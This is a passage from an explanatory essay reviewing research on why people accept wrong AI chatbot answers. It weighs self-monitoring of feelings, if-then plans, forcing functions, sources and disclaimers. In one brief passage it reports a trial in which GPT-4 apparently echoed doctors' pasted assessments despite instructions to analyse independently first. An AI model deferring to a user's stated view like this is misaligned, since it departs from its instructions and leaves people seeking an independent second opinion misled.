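Confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's prediction and then its explanation. The prediction made them more accurate but barely changed their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 without making them more accurate. Anyone who skipped a check because they felt more confident would have been responding to the explanation.

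Feelings may be least useful when an AI leaves something out, because there is no wrong statement to seem odd. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They could request an AI's plan, from which the researchers had removed an important step. People included that step in 15 per cent of their plans when they requested the AI's advice and 30 per cent when they didn't. Their confidence beforehand, in themselves or in the AI, did not predict whether they included it.

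People chose whether to request advice, so those who declined it may have known more about planning events. Colombatto and colleagues also advise caution because so few plans, with or without advice, included the step. But overall, plans made with advice covered 55 per cent of the points in a model answer, compared with 27 per cent for plans made without it. A more detailed plan may feel complete, which would make the missing step harder to notice. To find it, a person would probably have to list the steps they expected before reading the AI's plan.

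### When errors become rare

As models improve, fewer answers are worth checking. Under the main example's assumptions, a person who ignored feelings should check every answer from a chatbot that is wrong 3 per cent of the time and none from one that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If the error rate fell below about 0.6 per cent, checking would not be worthwhile even for someone with the example's hypothetical level of unease.

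A person who follows the rule can therefore let more errors through after a chatbot improves. If 3 per cent of answers are wrong and the person checks them all, 0.6 per cent stay wrong, but if the error rate falls to 2 per cent and the person stops checking, all of those errors remain. The person is still better off, because the average cost of checks and errors falls from $2.60 to $2 per answer. But if the errors harm someone else, such as a patient, L has to include that harm, or the person will save time by exposing the patient to more errors.

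In Lijo's model, a person can respond to a better AI by checking for less time instead of stopping altogether. If they know the AI's error rate and choose the best checking time, a better AI saves them time but leaves the finished work only as accurate as before, until checking is no longer worth doing at all.

Checks may also be less effective when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7 per cent of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30 per cent of the time when it appeared in 1 per cent of them. If something similar happens with AI errors, d falls along with p. In the main example, if d falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the value of checking a chatbot with a 3 per cent error rate falls from $2.40 to $1.80, which is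 less than the check costs.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on rare targets. People became readier to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. They seem to have wanted more evidence before reporting a target. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the published research may exaggerate this shift.

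The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, by contrast, people who got feedback and payment rejected more wrong answers, but the chatbot in that experiment was set to be wrong about half the time. When errors are rare, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was wrong, so people may learn not to expect errors.

Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering. Someone who notices something odd but wants more evidence, as in the earlier explanation, may feel a doubt they could act on, whereas someone whose mind has wandered may feel nothing, because they haven't taken in what is on the screen.

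Research on searching images for rare targets applies better to someone reading a long AI report or a large piece of code for an occasional mistake than to someone looking up the year a bridge opened, because a different date in the source is hard to miss. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automated diagnosis as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. They may therefore check too often overall and still miss many of the errors that remain.

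Rare errors also make it hard for people to learn which of their feelings to trust. In the example with 1,000 answers, the person felt uneasy 106 times and 98 of those were false alarms, so they might reasonably start to ignore the feeling. But someone who checked only when uneasy would find about six errors and never see the 12 that had caused no unease, so they could conclude that errors always make them uneasy.

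Checking some answers at random would correct that impression, but slowly. A hundred random checks of this chatbot would find only one or two errors. By the method Lijo uses, a person would need to check 119 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below the 2.5 per cent threshold, even if their checks caught every error.

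## Does watching one's own feelings reduce uncritical acceptance?

Few people will check a hundred answers at random to find out which of their feelings accompany errors. Writers on rationality recommend something cheaper, which is to notice a feeling as it happens and use it as a reminder to check. This is a form of self-monitoring, which means deliberately noticing one's own feelings or confidence while judging an answer. For it to stop someone using a chatbot's wrong date for a bridge, the person has to get through four steps:

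1. They notice the feeling, such as relief at having a date.
2. They identify its source, and see that any date would have brought the same relief.
3. They decide to check.
4. They check well enough to find the error.

If people manage each step 80 per cent of the time, they complete all four about 41 per cent of the time. If the check finds 30 per cent of errors, roughly the share physicians caught in messages drafted by AI, the figure drops to 15 per cent. No published experiment seems to have followed AI users through all four steps, but psychologists have studied several of the steps separately.

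### Tracing a feeling to its source

The theory of mood as information predicts that a mood loses its influence once people know where it came from. The best-known evidence for this is in two experiments from *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). Schwarz and Clore described these experiments in more detail in *Mood as Information* (2003).

In one experiment, 61 students sat in a small, soundproofed room and wrote at length about a happy or a sad event in their lives. The experimenters had told some of them that the room made people feel tense and depressed, told others that it made people feel elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. The students then rated how satisfied they were with their lives. Sad memories had little effect on the ratings of students who could blame the room for how they felt.

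In the other, an interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. People were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

In both experiments, drawing people's attention to a possible source of their mood changed their judgments only if the mood was bad. Schwarz and Clore had expected something like this, because people look for explanations of sadness more than of happiness. Relief is pleasant, so a chatbot user may never wonder where it came from.

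The experimenters also supplied the explanation for participants' feelings. In the soundproofed room that explanation was wrong, since the sadness came from the memory. People evidently accept a plausible source for a feeling without much scrutiny. Someone who asks why a chatbot's answer feels so satisfying could just as easily conclude that it feels that way because the answer is good.

The weather effect has not appeared in larger samples. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with a million, neither of which showed an effect of weather on life satisfaction. He also notes how large the original effect was, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse is smaller, at about 1.5. The original study divided 84 people between two kinds of weather and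 three versions of the interview, so each average came from only about 14 people and could vary widely by chance.

Simonsohn adds that these surveys do not refute the theory, because they did not measure mood. Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the theory more directly in nine studies of how mood affects people's judgments of their own well-being, and found weak effects. If a mood hardly influences a judgment, knowing where the mood came from can't improve the judgment much.

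### Anxiety from an unrelated task

Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté studied people who can already tell where their feelings come from. For *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* (2013), they tested students' emotional intelligence and then made some anxious by having them prepare a speech. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes the two experiments.

In the first study, 108 students chose between $1 and a one-in-ten chance of $10. In the second, 132 people decided whether to leave an email address for information about a flu-shot clinic, after hearing that skipping the shot was riskier. The researchers told half of them, before they decided, that the task they had just done could explain how they felt. The table shows how many took the riskier option after preparing a speech.

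| | Poor at understanding emotions | Good at understanding emotions |
|---|---|---|
| **Gambled for $10** | 16.7% | 48.3% |
| **Declined the flu-shot information, source of anxiety not explained** | 7.3% | 65.9% |
| **Declined the flu-shot information, source of anxiety explained** | 46.0% | 49.8% |

People who had written a grocery list instead of a speech made similar choices whatever their test score. So anxiety seems to have made people cautious mainly when they did not connect it with the speech, and a short explanation removed most of the difference. This is better evidence than the weather experiment that tracing a feeling to its source helps, because the researchers created the anxiety themselves and varied whether people knew what caused it. But the percentages are rough, because the second experiment had only about 33 people in each condition.

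Understanding their anxiety made people less cautious, but it didn't improve their decisions. A one in ten chance of $10 is worth $1 on average, the same as the sure payment, and Yip says that declining the flu-shot information wasn't necessarily wiser. If understanding anxiety also made people less cautious with a chatbot, someone who attributed their nervousness to a deadline might check an answer less, which would be a mistake if the answer was wrong.

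Relief also differs from this kind of anxiety in its cause. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Côté distinguishes incidental emotions, which come from something unrelated to the decision, from integral emotions, which the decision itself causes. He thinks integral emotions can be useful, since anxiety about a choice may be a sign that it calls for caution. A user's relief at a chatbot's answer is integral because the answer caused it, so tracing it won't reveal an irrelevant cause such as rain or a speech. The user has to make the less obvious inference that the relief came from having an answer and would have been much the same if the answer were wrong. Neither pair of experiments tested whether people can do that.

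### Telling feelings apart

People may find it easier to keep a feeling out of a decision if they can say exactly what they feel. Seo and Barrett (2007), in *Being Emotional During Decision Making*, followed 101 members of investment clubs for 20 business days. Each investor had an imaginary $10,000 to invest in 12 real stocks with hidden names, and earned $100 to $1,000 depending on the results. Every day, just before deciding, they rated how well each of 22 words, such as "nervous" and "calm", described their feelings.

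Seo and Barrett used these ratings to calculate how finely each investor distinguished between feelings. An investor whose ratings of sadness, anger and nervousness always rose and fell together was probably reporting a general bad feeling, while one whose ratings varied separately was telling the three apart. They also calculated how closely each investor's risk-taking followed their feelings from day to day.

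Investors who distinguished more precisely between their bad feelings were less influenced by their feelings when taking risks, and those who were less influenced earned higher returns. Investors who felt things more intensely also earned more, which counts against the common advice to ignore one's feelings.

But the first two links together imply only a weak correlation between distinguishing bad feelings and returns. Distinguishing bad feelings correlated at 0.23 with keeping feelings out of risk-taking, which correlated at 0.27 with returns. If distinguishing feelings helped only in this way, its correlation with returns would be about 0.06 (0.23 × 0.27). The actual correlation was −0.14, which is not significantly different from zero and provides no evidence that investors who told their feelings apart made more money.

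How well people could tell pleasant feelings apart, such as calm, happiness and excitement, was not significantly related to risk-taking or returns. Seo and Barrett suggest that people feel less pressure to manage good feelings, and so do less about them even when they can name them. In both this study and the 1983 experiments, the evidence that understanding a feeling reduces its influence comes from unpleasant feelings. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use relief, a pleasant feeling, as a warning.

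Both teams offer advice based on their findings. Seo and Barrett recommend frequent "self-audits", in which people ask themselves how they feel and why. Yip suggests asking the same two questions and then whether the feeling is relevant to the decision. Neither team tested whether people who follow this advice decide better. Seo and Barrett's investors all rated their feelings every day, so there was no comparison group that didn't. Côté believes that adults can learn to understand their emotions, but told Knowledge at Wharton that there is not yet much evidence for this.

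### Noticing the feeling in time

The investors had a form to fill in, whereas a chatbot user has to remember to monitor their own feelings. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), which concerns people looking for health information, notes that people may not monitor their own understanding unless they have difficulty or someone prompts them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which quick, fluent AI answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts this monitoring, especially among novices. If that is right, people are least likely to monitor themselves when an answer is easy to take in.

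People also have little time to notice their feelings. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues asked 998 people to judge whether news headlines were true and to pick emoticons for what each headline made them feel. Half picked the emoticons before judging the headline and half afterwards, a delay only as long as it took to answer a question. Those who picked emoticons first reported at least one emotion for 73 per cent of the headlines, compared with 65.6 per cent among those who judged first. The researchers suggest that feelings fade, so people are more likely to be aware of them as they happen.

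This comparison is also close to a trial of self-monitoring, since half the participants had to name their feelings before deciding what to believe. Naming them first made no significant difference to how participants judged true or false headlines. The test was mild, though, because everyone knew after the first headline that a question about feelings was coming, so both groups may have been watching theirs. Participants also weren't told what to do about a feeling once they noticed it. The result suggests that noticing alone doesn't help, which is what one would expect if people also have to trace the feeling to its source and decide to act.

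### The limits of looking inward

The best-known objection to introspection applies more to identifying the cause of a feeling than to noticing the feeling. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their own judgments and instead give a plausible explanation. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

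Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations and emotions. A chatbot user may therefore know that they feel relieved but be mistaken about why. They may also feel that they are carefully judging an answer when they are mostly responding to its length or friendly tone.

People can also understand a bias and still think it affects only others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described several classic reasoning errors to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. People generally considered themselves less prone than others, and those with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot.

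This blind spot could stop someone from checking an answer. They notice their relief and remember that relief can make people careless, but conclude that in their own case the answer is fine. West and colleagues also found that people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so admitting that one is as biased as everyone else may be a good start but doesn't appear to be enough.

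### Paying attention to a feeling without relying on it

Watching one's feelings could even do harm if people start to treat those feelings as evidence. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) ran four experiments in which 3,884 people rated the accuracy of headlines on a six-point scale. They told some participants to rely on emotion and others on reason. In three of the experiments, another group got neither instruction.

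People told to rely on emotion rated fake headlines 1.32 points above the bottom of the scale, 10 per cent higher than the 1.20 points among people given no instruction. Their ratings of true headlines did not change significantly. Telling people to rely on reason had no clear benefit for either kind of headline, perhaps because most people were already trying to do so. People given no instruction rated their use of reason at 3.90 out of 5, not far below the 4.14 among those told to use it.

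The harm was small, and it did not appear in the one experiment that recruited people through a different online platform. Martel and colleagues also acknowledge that such blunt instructions may have led some participants to respond as they thought the researchers wanted. More importantly, self-monitoring requires people to notice a feeling, not to believe whatever it suggests. Someone who opens a source because they feel relieved is treating the relief as a reason to check the answer.

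In practice, people may not distinguish between the two. Someone who has learned to look for unease before accepting an answer might take its absence as a sign that the answer is right and skip a check they would otherwise have made. Since many wrong answers cause no unease, people who monitor their feelings this way could accept more errors than people who never do.

Setting feelings aside does not seem to help either. In a second experiment, with 1,007 people, Bago and colleagues told one group to hide any feelings while reading headlines and another to adopt a detached, unemotional attitude. In the main analysis, neither group was significantly better than an uninstructed group at telling true headlines from false ones, although a later analysis suggested that hiding feelings might help a little. Two further experiments, each with about 3,000 people, did not confirm this. Across all 6,702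 people who were told to hide their feelings or got no instruction, hiding them made no significant difference to how well people told true and false headlines apart (p = 0.59).

The researchers did not verify that people had controlled their feelings. They suggest the instruction may have drawn people's attention to their emotions and away from clues about whether the headline was true. Trying to stay calm can also increase reliance on AI. Lammert's angry participants relied on it more when they were told to stay neutral.

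The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has published advice based on experiments by Martel and colleagues. According to this advice, emotional reactions to news are normal and even useful, but readers should pause and consider whether a headline is true or merely feels true. The feeling serves only as a cue to examine the claim. On a question of fact, though, the reader may still have to look up the answer.

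### Reflection prompts for AI users

An AI tool can prompt users to reflect so that they don't have to remember to do it themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a trial with 704 people in five groups, gave one group feedback about their own thinking (metacognitive feedback). The feedback reduced how much people delegated to an AI assistant, but it did not clearly make them better at judging their own answers.

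People who received the feedback had an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 among people who had the AI without the feedback. With about 75 to 80 usable results in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.14. The trial therefore doesn't show an improvement, though a useful one remains possible. The two groups were also about equally good at predicting their scores on a six-question final test. On average, people with the feedback solved 0.60 more questions than they had predicted, and people without it solved 0.53 more.

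This kind of feedback may change how much people use an assistant without helping them sense which answers are wrong. It could still reduce overreliance, because people who use the assistant less have fewer of its answers to accept. But they would also have fewer right answers to benefit from, and these measures of confidence don't show which effect is larger.

Prompts can also direct people's attention to the AI's work instead of their own state of mind. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether an AI's plans and drafts were ready to use. Some then got a prompt to examine the assumptions or consider what-if questions, and could revise their judgment afterward. The researchers measured how often people changed their minds, and separately measured how accurate their feedback was and how much they over-relied on the AI.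 Researchers need both kinds of measure because a prompt that only makes people doubtful would lead them to reject good plans along with bad ones.

Any prompt may also become less effective over time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to respond to it without thinking. It also warns that professionals who reflect only when the software prompts them may not develop the habit of reflecting on their own, or may lose it. Both predictions are plausible, but no one has yet followed users for long enough to test them.

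### Mindfulness

Mindfulness, or paying attention to one's present experience without judging it, seems well suited to reducing uncritical acceptance, since a mindful person might notice relief without immediately acting on it. In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026) examined mindfulness as a trait in people who could revise their judgments after input from an AI.

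A study of a trait can't show whether training would help, because naturally mindful people may differ from others in many ways. Revising a judgment can also make it worse. Ben, for example, gave up his correct answer of 5 cents for the chatbot's 10. A useful trial would train some people in mindfulness and then count how many right and how many wrong AI answers they accepted. No such trial appears to have been published.

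There appears to be no published trial in which AI users were asked to monitor relief or the urge to stop. The closest experiments concern confidence, thinking in general, or emotions about news. It is therefore unknown whether watching for relief reduces uncritical acceptance of AI answers, and the arguments that it does rest on findings about other feelings and other decisions.

### An if-then plan

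Writers on rationality discussed noticing one's feelings well before people used chatbots. In "Your Strength as a Rationalist" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled reading in an online chat that a man with chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky noticed that the story felt slightly forced, but he did not act on the feeling. He found a way to explain the story and gave advice as if it were true. It turned out to be false. He concluded that the sense of something being forced is among the most important feelings a truth-seeker can have.

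An if-then plan is meant to close that gap. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that has taught reasoning skills at workshops, calls such plans trigger-action plans. A person picks a specific trigger and a small action to follow it, then rehearses the pair until the trigger brings the action to mind. For chatbot answers, the plan could be "If I feel relieved, I open one source."

Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of such if-then plans for other goals and found that people who made them were considerably more likely to succeed, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. This evidence is mainly about deciding what to do. The person decides in advance, while they still care about getting the answer right, and so doesn't have to decide again when the question feels settled. Naming a trigger beforehand may also make it easier to notice. But a typical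 plan names a time or a place, such as taking a pill after breakfast, and a feeling is easier to miss.

The relief plan also doesn't require the person to work out what caused the feeling. They open a source whether the relief came from the answer, the chatbot's tone or the end of a long day. This avoids both the problem Nisbett and Wilson described and the blind spot, as long as the person follows the plan without stopping to ask whether the relief is justified.

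The plan helps less with the quality of the check. Someone who opened one source about animals and mirrors could have found the chatbot's wrong answer repeated there. A better plan would specify what counts as a source, such as the original study for a scientific claim or the package leaflet for a medicine's dose. It could also limit the trigger to answers the person is about to act on, so that they don't stop to check trivia.

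If a trial found that people with this plan caught more errors, relief might explain little of the improvement. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, checking the 802 that brought relief would find about 14.4 errors, while checking 802 at random would find about 12.8. Nearly all the benefit would come from checking so many answers. To show that the feeling matters, researchers would have to compare the plan with one that leads to the same number of checks at arbitrary moments.

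With the same invented figures, Yudkowsky's sense that something is forced would be a better trigger for checking. Checking the 106 answers that caused unease would find 6.4 errors, while checking 106 random answers would find 1.7. But people may be worse at sensing errors than the example assumes, since Yazan's participants opened web pages no more often for wrong answers than for right ones.

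## What else makes people check, and at what cost?

A plan to open a source after feeling relieved works only if the person notices the relief. Employers and software designers can avoid that problem by changing something outside the person, such as the reward for a right answer or when the AI's answer appears. A good change lowers the share of wrong answers people accept without making them reject many right ones, and it takes less time and patience than dealing with the errors would.

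### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment with trick puzzles produced one of the clearer improvements. They paid 238 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got neither money nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0 per cent. Those with pay and feedback also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6.

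Participants with pay and feedback therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they still adopted more than half of the wrong ones. Much of the benefit probably came from working harder on the puzzles. On one puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, 64.2 per cent of those with pay and feedback were correct, compared with 42.4 per cent of the others. Someone who works out the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is also checking the chatbot's answer.

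The study can't separate the effects of pay and feedback, because every participant got both or neither. Pay gives people a reason to do the sum, and people learn from feedback that their first thought is often wrong and that this chatbot makes mistakes. To find out which mattered, Shaw and Nave would have needed one group with only pay and another with only feedback.

Other experiments hint that feedback did more than pay. Feedback more than halved how often the always-wrong assistant persuaded people in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, whereas pay alone helped only a little with the film questions used by Marcoccia and colleagues. But pay had less room to help with those questions, because people can't work out something like the colour of a cartoon turtle by thinking harder. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites evidence that people overrely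 less when checking is more worthwhile, so pay may help on tasks where effort improves the answers.

Feedback is also hard to give outside a laboratory, because someone has to know the right answer already, and then the user hardly needs the chatbot. Feedback is more practical in training, or in work such as programming, where mistakes often show up on their own.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

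Doctors use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted three for AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to ask for it.

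When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64 per cent of the time and chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. People using the forcing designs followed it 48 per cent of the time and chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People who had no AI chose correctly on 49 per cent of the same questions, so even with the forcing designs, people did much worse with a wrong AI than with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

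Across all the questions, however, people were about equally accurate with the ordinary and forcing designs, at 56 and 57 per cent. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so people with the forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67 per cent compared with 72. By these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. People also found the forcing designs more complex. On the harder task of getting both ingredients right when the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy thinking improved significantly.

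Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. Jones and colleagues had everyone answer before talking to the assistant, but people still often gave in to false arguments.

One reason is that answering first helps only some people. Chloe, who typed the chatbot's "10 cents" without trying the puzzle, would have had to try it. But Anna had already thought of 10 cents, so the chatbot would still have confirmed her mistake. Ben already had the right answer and gave it up. Like Ben, clinicians in a study described in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* dropped their own correct decision for a computerised diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases.

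*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 doctors used a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss difficult cases, either from the start or after writing their own assessment. Those who used it from the start scored 85 per cent on average, and those who wrote their own assessment first scored 82 per cent, a difference that was not significant. But the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points. They also took 57 seconds less per case, though that could be chance. The AI alone scored nearly 90 per cent, and nobody planted errors in its advice, so the trial was better suited to detecting the drawbacks of answering first than the benefits.

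Everett and colleagues also noticed that when doctors pasted their own assessments into the chat, the AI's assessment seemed to follow theirs, although its instructions were to analyse the case independently first. People who want an independent second opinion can therefore write down their own answer outside the chat.

Answering first also takes time that people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with too little time wrote better essays if they could use a language model from the start, while those with enough time tended to do better if they started without it. The study measured essay quality, not how many false claims people accepted.

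### Delays, obstacles and questions

A forced delay slows people down on right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a 30-second wait lowered acceptance of a chatbot's wrong answers from 64 to 48 per cent, the average effect of the forcing designs tested by Buçinca and colleagues. If the chatbot were wrong 2 per cent of the time, a user would wait 25 minutes in total for each wrong answer, and the delay would stop them from accepting about one in six of those wrong answers. Avoiding one mistake would therefore take more than two and a half hours of waiting. That might be reasonable for someone checking a dose of medicine, but not for someone looking up when a bridge was built.

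Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six obstacles on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One showed the chatbot's reply for only 15 seconds at a time. Another blurred it unless the user held down four keys at opposite ends of the keyboard, and a third made users draft their own reply first. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six increased workload and time and made people feel that the finished text was more their own. Chen and Gero had already dropped designs with longer waits because these risked feeling punitive. They did not test whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, and people can feel that a text is theirs without having checked it.

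It is unclear whether questions would be a better use of the time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested questions about assumptions and what-if questions with 214 people and five projects, three of which contained deliberate errors. People asked about assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people asked what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and projects linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no questions.

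The questions did not noticeably increase overall workload. People who got both kinds of question rated them as more helpful than people who got only one kind did, but getting both did not clearly improve their judgments. A designer who relied on users' ratings could therefore choose the wrong prompt.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation might make an answer easier to check by giving the reader something to examine. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues tested this by varying whether a chatbot's answers to hard factual questions came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

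| | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **With an explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **With sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **With both** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Kim and colleagues showed people only an answer, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones.

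The difference is probably due to where the evidence comes from. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, it also writes the explanation, so the reader gets reasons in favour of the mistake. A careful reader can catch an explanation that contradicts itself, and agreement with wrong answers was 69.7 per cent when the explanation did so and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. But a consistent explanation gives the reader no outside evidence. A source can disagree with the chatbot, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the chatbot when its links contradicted it.

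Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link still got only 37.0 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24.2 per cent among those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. Compared with the answer alone, sources added about 11 seconds per question when the chatbot was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, perhaps because people had a conflict to resolve.

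The sources were also mostly accurate, which matters because a link helps only if the linked page is more accurate than the answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many of the web pages available to participants were inaccurate.

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Anyone can check a chatbot's explanation that the ball costs 5 cents because $0.05 and $1.05 make $1.10. But if a chatbot gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and adds that construction took four years, that detail is as hard to check as the date.

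Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared aids for people whose only task was to check AI answers. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. People judged each answer using the whole article, the three passages most relevant to the answer, or an explanation by another AI. The acceptance rates in the table are estimated from the overall rates of acceptance and accuracy.

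| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted a wrong answer** | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| **Accepted a right answer** | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| **Seconds per correct judgment** | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| **Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7)** | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The explanation saved the most time but more than doubled the acceptance of wrong answers. People felt about equally sure of their judgments with all three aids, so their confidence did not reveal the additional missed errors. Overall accuracy did not reveal them either. It did not differ significantly between the aids, because people with the explanation made up for many missed errors by accepting nearly every right answer.

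The passages saved time, and people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with the explanation. But people with passages also rejected more right answers, mainly when an answer combined several parts of the article, perhaps because the passages left some of those parts out. Irons and colleagues had told the second AI to justify each answer, so an explanation that gave reasons for and against the answer might do less harm.

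### Disclaimers and highlighting

Many chatbots carry a warning that they can make mistakes. Such warnings are very easy to add, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on AI errors, found that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

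Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result from a disclaimer, though only on one task. They had 400 people answer two logic problems from a law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some got the advice with a reminder to verify it, some got it with coloured highlighting on words generated with less certainty, and some got it without the final answer, so that they had to work it out.

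When ordinary advice contradicted people's first answer on the logic problems, they followed it 56 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 66 per cent if it was right. These figures were 44 and 71 per cent with the reminder, 38 and 52 per cent with highlighting, and 37 and 58 per cent with the final answer left out. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed. None of the three measures improved it for the jars.

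Half of the advice on the logic problems was wrong, which makes rejecting advice look more useful than it usually is. Suppose a chatbot contradicts people 1,000 times and is wrong in 20 of those cases. If highlighting had the same effect as on the logic problems, people would follow about 4 fewer wrong answers and reject about 137 more right ones. People's drop in following right advice was not statistically significant, so the 137 could be much smaller. But even a tenth of it would outweigh the benefit, unless following a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

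The measures also had different drawbacks. The reminder took people little extra time. Leaving out the final answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to their first attempt. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it made them less confident. Yet on the logic problems, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly chose whether to follow the advice than after they chose correctly.

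Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every answer, though their own participants saw it only four times. Blanchard and colleagues think more specific warnings are promising, and cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors on three kinds of task. A user who knows that a chatbot often gets the dates of minor bridges wrong can check those dates and leave the rest, whereas a general warning applies equally to every answer.

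### Seeing the machine fail

People may take a warning more seriously after they have seen a failure. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process, helped by an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information they needed to verify its advice. But participants still tended to check too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked least. With so few people, the experiment was better at detecting a change in checking than a change in how much wrong advice people accepted.

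Seeing a machine fail can also make people trust it too little, as the low bids for an AI tool in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggest. Training that includes failures should therefore show people which kinds of questions the machine gets wrong. If they learn only that it can fail, they may reject right answers as well. They may also become less careful again after months of using the machine without noticing a mistake.

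### Having to answer for mistakes

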